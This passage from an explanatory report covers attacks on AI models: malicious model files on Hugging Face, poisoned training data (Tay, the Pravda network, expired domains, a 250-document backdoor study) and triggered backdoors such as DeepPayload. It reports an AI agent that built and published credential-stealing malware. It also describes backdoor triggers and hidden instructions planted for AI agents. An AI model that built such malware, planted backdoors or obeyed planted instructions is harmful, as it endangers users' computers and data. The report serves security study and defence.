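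Others who search for malicious models have run into the same problem. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model hubs, relied on people reading the code to separate experiments from attacks. They found that some of the flagged code came from researchers' experiments and posed no direct harm. In *Third-party scanner*, which announces the use of JFrog's scanner on the hub, Hugging Face notes that "code contained within model weights is not always malicious". "Model weights" here means the file that stores the weights, where the code sits alongside the numbers.

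### Who uploaded goober2 and baller13

JFrog studied one upload more closely because its payload was more intrusive than the usual demonstration. A new user named baller423 had uploaded a PyTorch model called goober2. Loading the model opened a remote shell to a fixed network address, and the payload had separate versions for Windows and for other systems. This was a reverse shell, meaning that the victim's computer made the connection. Reverse shells suit attackers because firewalls usually block incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones.

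The address belonged to KREOnet, a South Korean research and education network, which JFrog took as possible evidence that researchers were involved. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because ownership records for an address do not identify the person using a particular machine. An intruder could have received the connections on a hacked university computer. The address also shows where the shell connected, not where the model was uploaded from. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* overlooks this when it calls KREOnet the apparent origin of goober2 "and many other flagged models". JFrog's post connects only goober2 to that network.

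After goober2 disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same payload, with different addresses, in other models. One was baller13, from a user called star23, and its address led to a commercial data centre. The similar names suggest a link between the two accounts. The uploader used baller13's model card, the page that describes a model, to tell people not to download it.

A warning like that is hard to explain as part of an ordinary attack, since an attacker wants victims. It doesn't make the file safe, though, because software can load a model without anyone reading the card. JFrog describes a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library (CVE-2023-6730) that made this easier. A user who downloaded an innocent-looking model could trigger the download of a second model and run the code in it.

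Users reported that another star23 model, shown as baller8 in JFrog's screenshot, contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face blocked it after several reports. JFrog takes the reports as a sign that these users were victims. They may have been, but they could also have learned that the file was dangerous by inspecting it or from the "unsafe" label that Hugging Face puts on suspicious pickles. JFrog does not describe anything an intruder did on a user's computer.

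To learn more about the uploader, JFrog set up a decoy machine, isolated from its real networks, with fake secrets and the kind of software a data scientist would have. The machine connected to the uploader's server, but nobody sent it any commands, and the connection dropped after a day.

The successful connection shows that somebody had a server ready to receive it, so the address in the payload was real. The silence is harder to interpret. A researcher who only wanted to see whether anyone would load the file had no reason to type anything, but a criminal might have been asleep or might have recognised the decoy. Suppose a researcher would stay silent for a day 90% of the time and a criminal 50% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the silence raises the probability of a researcher from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. These rates are guesses, but with any plausible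 guesses, one quiet day on one machine changes the odds only a little.

JFrog concluded that the uploaders may have been researchers or AI practitioners. It also criticised them, because security researchers are not supposed to publish working attacks, and this one connected to a real address. A harmless signal to a server would have shown just as well that the code ran. The warning on baller13's card suggests that it was probably an experiment. The evidence that goober2 was also an experiment is weaker, and consists mostly of the Korean address and the resemblance to star23's uploads. Loading either file could have given a stranger control of the user's computer, whatever the uploader intended.

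### The two models ReversingLabs found

In *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (February 2025), ReversingLabs described two models it had found on the hub. Both were in PyTorch's format and carried a payload that opened a remote shell to a fixed address. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either model because of how the files were malformed. ReversingLabs named the technique "nullifAI".

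One model was called ballr7, and the other, from an account called who-r-u0000, was named with a long row of zeros. Neither name would attract many users, and neither model imitated a popular one. ReversingLabs lists a single network address among the technical traces, which suggests that the same person or group made both models. "Ballr7" resembles the names in JFrog's report, but ReversingLabs does not connect its find to JFrog's.

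The ReversingLabs post says the files "look more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method". CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* attributes this judgement to Karlo Zanki, the reverse engineer who wrote the post, and contrasts it with evidence of an active attack. But Zanki considered the method a legitimate threat to developers. In its press release of 6 February, ReversingLabs (2025) described the post as a study of how "threat actors" operate and did not stress the proof-of-concept reading in its opening lines. A journalist working from the release alone could easily have reported an attack.

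ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed Picklescan to catch code in malformed files. JFrog reported the previous year that Hugging Face marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe but left them available for download. According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options for pickle: ban it, do nothing, or make its use as safe as possible. It chose the third, so it depends on a scanner that can recognise new ways of evading detection.

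MITRE describes the case with less doubt in its ATLAS record. It identifies the actor as an unknown "adversary" and the target as Hugging Face users, and describes the corruption of the files as "seemingly" deliberate. It omits ReversingLabs' opinion that the models looked like proofs of concept. It also omits that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files as uploaded, a practical obstacle for any attacker. A user who tried would probably have got an error message, and the code would have run only if they first unpacked the file in some other way.

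MITRE's record lists no victim and describes the later steps as conditional. The payload runs "if" a user loads the model, and someone who relies on the hub "would" have their supply chain compromised. Two uploads by an unknown person are weak grounds for calling the case an Incident, especially since the finder itself thought they were a test. Still, MITRE had some reason for its choice, because the files were on a public hub, they contained working code, and nobody has claimed them as research. Under MITRE's definitions, an Incident can also raise a technique's maturity label to Realized.

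A second public catalog also includes the case. The entry, *nullifAI*, is by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source software for cloud computing. It classifies the case under attacks on trust and signing, which makes sense because the attack works only on someone who trusts a file from a stranger.

### No reported change in what the models answer

Neither JFrog nor ReversingLabs claims that a model gave altered answers. JFrog's post describes what happens while a model loads and reports no test of goober2's or baller13's output. JFrog uses "backdoor", in both the title and the text, to mean a way into the victim's computer. The files ReversingLabs found break off soon after the malicious code has run, so loading fails and the user has no working model to query.

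In a later post about its work with Hugging Face, JFrog distinguishes between two kinds of attack. Code hidden in a model file can run when a program loads the model, and a tampered model can also do harm when it makes a prediction. The malicious files found in 2024 and 2025 are attacks of the first kind.

Researchers who search for malicious models often count only those that contain malicious code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) considers a model malicious if it performs dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running system commands. By that definition PoisonGPT is not malicious, because it only calculates the next word. The definition makes sense for a study of code, but people who see the result quoted without it may not realize that it excludes models like PoisonGPT.

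ATLAS numbers the two kinds of tampering separately. MITRE maps the malware in the ReversingLabs case to technique AML.T0018.002. A record about models in exposed storage uses AML.T0018.000 for changes to the weights and AML.T0018.001 for changes to the architecture. All three fall under the parent number AML.T0018, so a search or count by the parent number returns malware and altered weights together.

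### Finds with clearer intent

In several later cases, an innocent explanation is less plausible, mainly because the uploaders impersonated somebody and the code stole data. In May 2025, a user called ai-aliyun published packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, under names that suggested tools for the AI services of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) describes two packages, and ReversingLabs found a third. When a developer used one of them, it loaded a file called model.pt. Code in that file sent a remote server the settings file of Git, a program for tracking changes to code, along with information about the computer.

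*MAL-2025-5094* (2025), an entry in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities, attributes "clearly malicious intent" to the campaign and says the file only pretended to be an AI model. SC Media's *Malicious PyPI packages exploit ML models to deploy infostealer* reports that the packages had almost 1,600 downloads before PyPI removed them. Some of those downloads will have been automated, but a developer who installed and used one of the packages would have lost data without doing anything unusual.

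Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* (last updated July 2026) reports a suspicious Hugging Face account with four PyTorch files. The files Rapid7 analysed downloaded a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer, either directly or through another script. The account also hosted a copy of the trojan. The attacker hid the server controlling the trojan behind a Cloudflare service. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them.

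Rapid7 lists the sizes of three of the four files. Two are 495 bytes and the third is 1,583 bytes. PyTorch usually stores each weight in at least two bytes, so even the largest file has room for fewer than 800 weights, and the malicious command takes up some of that space. GPT-J has about six billion weights. These files almost certainly contained no usable model that could have been poisoned.

Rapid7 attributes the files to malicious actors but reports no victims. The trojan came from VShell, a toolkit that its developer designed for red teams and that suspected Chinese state hackers have also used, so the tool alone doesn't prove a crime. But a demonstration doesn't need a hidden server and a complete remote-control program. A red team on a paid assignment might use both, but leaving them on a public hub would be reckless.

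The most conspicuous case came in May 2026, when a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a new OpenAI model almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Its instructions told users to run a script that supposedly started the model but downloaded a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots. The security company HiddenLayer, which exposed the repository, found six more with a similar script.

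Here the malware came through a separate script, not a model file, so a user who copied only the weights would have escaped it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports HiddenLayer's assessment that the download figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". The real number of victims could be anywhere from none to thousands, and neither account names a victim.

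ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's research on a November 2026 case involving a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its files were a program for stealing passwords and access keys. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built and published it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the program had reported back from a real victim.

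In the same month, a researcher who writes as Düzgün reported a campaign in which the attackers did change a model's output. The models used GGUF, a common format for running language models on a home computer. According to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the attackers stored a Windows trojan at the end of the model file. Later they altered the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Anyone who checked the template before that change would have found nothing wrong.

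*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the attack looked to a user. The model worked normally, except that every answer began with a line of commands. The computer was infected only if the user ran the commands. The trojan could then steal passwords from three browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency for the attackers when the computer was idle.

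The weights were intact. The trojan came after them in the file, in a part that programs for running models never read. Düzgün's free checking tool can produce a clean copy of such a file that keeps the original weights. The altered answers came entirely from the template. The model printed the commands to every user in every reply, without a trigger, which made the attack easy to notice.

Düzgün's title claims more than 2,400 victims, based on 2,428 downloads of five models. Three of the models belonged to another campaign, which used hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script that Düzgün could not recover. Only people who ran the suggested commands, or whose agents followed the instructions, could have become victims, and nobody has counted them.

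### Direct harm and poisoned answers

A security officer might object that this focus on weights overlooks how much harm users suffer. Loading a malicious file can give a thief their passwords within seconds, while a false answer about the moon landing does them little harm. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run files from the fake OpenAI repository to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it and change every password stored on it. Asking PoisonGPT about Yuri Gagarin would not call for any of these steps.

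The objection is strong. A poisoned answer does harm only if a user asks the right question, believes the answer and acts on it. If one user in a thousand asks the question and one in ten of those acts on the answer, the edit harms one user in 10,000. A working code payload can harm everyone who loads the file on a suitable system. Based on the evidence from 2024 to 2026, a developer who downloads models from strangers has far more reason to worry about code than about altered weights.

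The comparison changes when the people who load a model are not the people who use it. One company may load a model once and offer it to a million customers. A code payload would be a serious attack on the company's server and might reach customer data from there. A false answer about a drug dose would go straight to customers, and the company's malware scanner would not detect it. If such answers harmed one customer in 10,000, they would harm 100 people.

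The remedies differ too. A scanner can inspect a pickle file's instructions without running them, but neither scanning nor converting the file to safetensors would have helped against PoisonGPT.

A code payload could also be the first step towards changing weights. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a demonstration in which HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors. An attacker who did the same could propose changes to other people's models and replace them. JFrog, ReversingLabs and Rapid7 describe no such step in the files they found.

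## Tay, VirusTotal and planted web text: poisoned training data

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's file may still be able to plant training data, which MITRE calls "Poison Training Data". The *Poison Training Data* page in PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of ATLAS gives the technique the maturity label "realized" and lists three case studies. One is a researchers' exercise, and the other two are Incidents: the Tay chatbot of 2016 (AML.CS0009) and a wave of odd ransomware files on VirusTotal in 2020 (AML.CS0002). If the list is complete, those two Incidents are the only basis for the label.

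MITRE's definition covers attempts to modify a dataset or its labels, so a case can qualify even if nobody has shown that a model learned anything from the modified data. In both Incidents, it is uncertain whether a model did.

### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot had the persona of a young American woman, and Microsoft wanted its replies to amuse people. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular users.

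Trouble started within hours of Tay's launch. According to MITRE, users of the message board 4chan coordinated an attack, encouraging people to tweet abuse at the bot until it used similar language towards others. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours. The next day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

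Nobody disputes that Tay posted the tweets or that they hurt people, but it remains unclear why Tay wrote what it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* collects 28 reports on the episode and lists Twitter users as the harmed party. One report, from the Guardian, covers Tay's brief comeback, when it tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and went offline again.

### How much Tay echoed and how much it learned

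Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate tweets. A dictated tweet could be offensive and newsworthy without being evidence of learning, because a bot with fixed weights would have posted it too.

An unchanged model can also produce an offensive tweet without dictation. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data, and a model trained on public conversation tends to answer abuse the way people in those conversations do, so a loaded question can be enough. Tay also kept a record of each user. If it stored someone's insults and used them in later replies to the same person, its behaviour towards that person changed, but the change was in a stored profile and nobody else would have noticed it.

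To count as poisoning in MITRE's sense, abuse from some users had to change the replies that Tay gave other users. Microsoft could have built Tay to update its weights from new conversations, or to save users' phrases in a shared pool and draw replies from it. The 4chan users' messages would have changed the weights only under the first design.

There is some evidence that Tay learned from its users. MITRE writes that conversations could influence Tay directly and that the inflammatory content went to "other users", as one would expect if it had learned. eWeek describes Tay as "parroting and ultimately generating" offensive conversations. Tay was also supposed to get smarter with use, so it presumably had some way of learning from use. The "repeat after me" function points the other way, as does the spokesperson's phrase "commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a feature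 than the corruption of a training set.

None of this comes with numbers. The obvious test would be to ask the launch and shutdown versions of Tay the same harmless questions from new accounts and count the offensive replies. Microsoft could have run it, but no such comparison seems to be public. A cruder method would be to sort the tweets into dictated, provoked and unprovoked. That would put an upper limit on the share that learning could explain, although an unprovoked insult might also come from the original training data. A Wired article listed in the AI Incident Database called it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what went wrong.

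Both things probably happened, but outsiders can't estimate the proportions. Users' abuse of Tay is well documented, but data poisoning is not. Tay was not a backdoor under any interpretation, because no particular input triggered the behaviour.

### The mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and scan it with many antivirus products. Security companies also collect samples from it, so large numbers of strange uploads could end up in the data they use to build their detectors.

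According to MITRE's record, McAfee's research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had reached the platform within a short time. McAfee found that they were all equivalent when compared by their strings (the readable text inside a program) and 74% to 98% similar when compared by their code. They also all had the same compile time, the moment the source code became a working program.

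McAfee concluded that somebody had used a tool called metame to produce many variants of one ransomware file, which would explain these findings. Metame replaces a program's instructions with different ones that have the same effect, such as "add 1" twice instead of "add 2". This changes the code but leaves the text inside the file as it was. The rewriting sometimes went wrong, and some of the variants would not run, but security vendors still labelled them as the same ransomware.

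Uploads like these poison a detector only if a vendor trains on them. MITRE describes the uploads and the labels, but it doesn't identify any model that was retrained or any verdict that changed. The labels don't show that poisoning occurred, because vendors label new files with the detectors or analysts they already have. Those labels might then be used in the next round of training.

The labels may not even have been wrong. An attacker who poisons the toy spam filter plants spam marked as legitimate, but a broken copy of a ransomware program is still a copy of that program, and a vendor could reasonably file it under the same name. Training on such copies might do damage, for instance by leading the detector to flag harmless programs that contain filler similar to what metame inserts. It might also make the detector better at recognising rewritten ransomware.

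The uploader's purpose is just as uncertain. The uploader could have been someone trying to corrupt training data, a criminal testing which variants escaped the scanners, or a student trying out metame. MITRE's record identifies neither the uploader nor the ransomware family and cites no references, so McAfee's name is the only lead for checking the case. The public evidence shows only that somebody put altered files into a pool of data that vendors use.

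### The Pravda network and chatbots that search

The most prominent claim about poisoned training data since 2025 has concerned Russian propaganda. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

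These sites have very few readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. It suspected that the articles were meant for machines, and it introduced the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence language models. Its article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is fairly careful about motive and refers to a "potential intent".

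John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, did state such an aim openly. He told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His speech is good evidence of what he wanted, weaker evidence of what TigerWeb was doing, and no evidence of success.

A Pravda article could affect a chatbot's answer in two ways, only the first of which is data poisoning. The developer may have trained the model on the article, so that it influenced the weights. Or the chatbot may search the web when a user asks a question, find the article and add its text to the model's context. In that case the weights don't change, and the influence ends when the article drops out of the search results.

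NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about whether the claim was true, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

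A few months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they entered 13 prompts into four chatbots, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories that had appeared only on Pravda sites.

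| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Responses that repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Responses with a link to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| What counted as repeating the claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |

The two studies differ by a factor of nearly seven on how often chatbots repeated the claims, but only by half on how often they linked to Pravda sites, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and merely urged caution. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or tried to extract it. A chatbot that accepts the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" may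 have got the falsehood from the question. NewsGuard's report does not break the results down by type of prompt, so it is unclear how many of the 151 answers followed a neutral prompt.

### Why neither audit measured training

NewsGuard itself switches between describing the two routes. It first accuses the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which means web search, and later explains LLM grooming as saturating training data.

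The NewsGuard report's most vivid examples involve web search rather than training data. Asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez published the report on 6 March. The chatbot had found the article by searching, since a company would otherwise have had to collect it, train a model on it and release that model in two weeks.

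The other answers are harder to trace. Of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no Pravda link. That minimum assumes that every answer with a link repeated the claim, but NewsGuard mentions some that debunked it, so the true number is higher. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. The rest may have found the claim on another site, since the network only republishes what others have written. They may also have taken it from the prompt or made it up. Some may have learned it in training, and there was time for this because the oldest claims date from 2022. The audit gives no way to tell these possibilities apart.

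Alyukov and colleagues argue that "data voids", topics with little reliable coverage, explain the results better than grooming does. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or spread it. They reason that successful grooming would have made Pravda links appear in response to all kinds of prompts, but 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and the other 20 from the researchers' own questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, though about a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

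This is a convincing account of search, but as an argument about training it has the same problem as NewsGuard's audit. A model that had absorbed Pravda's articles in training would repeat their claims without a link, so counting links can't detect it. The 5% figure is more relevant, since a thoroughly groomed model ought to have agreed with the false claims more often. But the sample is effectively smaller than 416 responses. Those came from putting 13 questions to four chatbots eight times each, and three of the chatbots gave matching verdicts to repeated prompts at least 96% of the time, so the repeats added little information.

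A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a propagandist could look for voids and fill them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this, but they argue that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like targeting. The term "grooming" is now used for this case too. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) applies it to attempts to influence chatbots by targeting voids, an attack that needs no training.

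The Truth Social question shows how quickly search-based results can change. In NewsGuard's audit, six of ten chatbots repeated the claim that Zelensky had banned Trump's social network. In April the prompt produced no Pravda links, according to the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In November the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the claim false and pointed to fact-checkers. The developers may have improved their chatbots. NewsGuard's widely reported debunking may also have filled the void, which would support the rival theory.

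To test whether models learned a false story in training, researchers could turn off web search and compare models whose training data ended before the network began spreading the story with models whose data ended afterward. If only the later models repeated the story, and did so when the prompt didn't suggest it, training would be the likely cause.

### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies and concludes that government control of the media already affects what models write, through their training data. The original audits dated from 2023 and 2024, and co-author Solomon Messing describes a follow-up with newer models on his site, solomonmg. The team gave the models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media and asked them to supply the rest. The newer models did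 so substantially more often than the older ones. A model that completes such a phrase without searching must have the words in its weights in some form.

State media can make up a large share of the web text a model learns from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media account for as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

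This makes it plausible that Pravda articles could also influence a model through training. The network's links have spread to places that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data. They knew of no earlier model with this kind of propaganda filter. If they are right, other models may well have trained on Pravda text.

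Still, state media differ from poisoning because governments have controlled newspapers since long before language models existed, mostly to influence human readers, and developers collected the articles along with everything else. Showing that the Pravda network poisoned a deployed model would require separating its contribution from that of the state media it copies, which may be impossible when the text is the same.

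### Sixty dollars' worth of expired domains

An attacker who publishes text cannot be sure that a developer will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to remove much of this uncertainty. ATLAS lists the work as case AML.CS0025, an Exercise.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the attacker's picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the person who uses it see different things.

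"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" checked the domains in ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images.

They then bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it fetched at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, and their server answered every image request with an error message.

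To test whether the swapped pictures would change a model, they simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They set a budget of $1,000 for domains, since an attacker who can't alter the captions has to buy domains whose captions already suit the attack. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second experiment, they got a safety filter to classify a harmless picture as pornographic in more than 90% of attempts. Both attacks target one chosen picture, so they resemble the edited fact in PoisonGPT more than a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

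Wikipedia has a related weakness. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes on a published schedule, copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker who calculates when the snapshot will reach an article can insert a false sentence just beforehand. The sentence will stay in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the live page.

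Carlini and colleagues also looked for earlier attackers by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the CC3M dataset, for which they had the original pictures, only one domain fit, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but more than 170 million images had changed in some way and they could inspect only a sample of the domains by hand. This is one of the few real searches for poisoned training data in the wild, and it found none, at least in the datasets of 2022.

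As a defence, a dataset's maker can publish a checksum for every image, and the downloading software can reject any file that doesn't match. The makers of six of the ten datasets adopted the researchers' version of this defence. But the software also rejects images that a website has merely resized, so users lose some harmless data.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because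 they train on more text.

Researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for every combination, for a total of 72. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

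The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

The toy spam filter gives an idea of why the amount of clean data might matter so little. A common training rule changes each weight after each email by

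change = step size × (correct answer − filter's answer) × number of times the string occurs

If "zqv" does not occur in an email, the last factor is zero and the weight for "zqv" does not change. Only the planted emails change it, so their number determines the outcome, whether there are ten thousand ordinary emails or ten million. A language model, by contrast, has no weight that belongs to one phrase alone, and training on clean text does change what it has learned about the trigger. In a further experiment on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched the output from English to German. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

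These are weight-level backdoors with secret triggers, but the researchers trained the models for the purpose and put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. An outsider would have to get 250 documents past a developer's collection and filtering, and the backdoor would then have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The pretraining experiments don't test either step. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training so that a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and again the absolute number of examples mattered most. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers often get from contractors rather than the open web.

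Souly and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to teach a model a response to a secret trigger phrase it has never seen. Their figure of 250 doesn't show how many it would take to change an answer on a subject the web already covers widely, so it can't establish that the Pravda network has succeeded with its 3.6 million articles a year. Nothing else in the training data contains the trigger, whereas a false claim about Zelensky competes with everything else people have written about him, including the debunkings.

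## Triggered backdoors outside the weights: mobile apps and chat templates

Souly and colleagues put a secret trigger into models' weights by training them on planted text. In two exercises that ATLAS lists, researchers showed that an attacker can get similar behaviour without changing the weights the developer trained. In 2021, a team added a small detector to the image models inside Android apps (AML.CS0013). In 2025 and 2026, another team altered the chat templates of language models (AML.CS0064). Unlike PoisonGPT, which had no trigger apart from the question itself, these models respond to a sticker in a photo or a phrase in a message. Without it, the same model handles the same task correctly, so both cases are backdoors even by the stricter definition.

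### A switch in the computation graph

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on models that developers have already built into finished apps. Earlier methods trained the backdoor into the weights, which doesn't work on an app's compiled model because its weights are frozen. But the compiled file still contains the computation graph, so Li and colleagues wrote software that unpacks the graph, adds new steps and repacks the file.

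The new steps include a small neural network, called the trigger detector, that receives the same picture as the original model and estimates the probability that a chosen object is in it. A switch then picks either the original model's answer or one that the attacker has fixed in advance. An ordinary program would use an if-statement for this, but a computation graph offers only mathematical operations, so Li and colleagues built the switch from those. If f(x) is the original model's answer to picture x, g(x) the detector's probability and t the attacker's answer, the altered model returns

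s × t + (1 − s) × f(x)

where s is 1 if g(x) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model outputs 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog" when given a photo of a cat, and the attacker's fixed output is 0.01 and 0.99. Without the trigger, s is 0, so the first term is zero and the user gets 0.90 and 0.10. If somebody holds the trigger object next to the cat, s becomes 1, so the second term is zero and the user gets 0.01 and 0.99. The original model still classifies the animal as a cat, but the switch discards its output.

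An attacker needs only five to ten photos of the trigger object to train the detector. A program pastes them into thousands of pictures from a public dataset, varying the size, angle and brightness. Training takes about an hour. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model under attack, so the same detector can be added to many different apps.

### How well the trigger worked

Li and colleagues asked 30 people to photograph three trigger objects in different surroundings, and ran the detector on the photos.

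| Trigger object | Photos with the trigger that the detector caught | Alarms that were correct | All photos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter "T" | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

In *DeepPayload*'s tests, a photo with the icon triggered the backdoor 89.3% of the time, and one with the handwritten letter did so slightly more than half the time. The abstract gives the success rate as 93.5%, but that is the detector's overall accuracy for its best trigger, the icon, and it includes photos without the icon that the detector correctly ignored. An attacker could probably raise these rates by holding the trigger closer to the camera or in better light.

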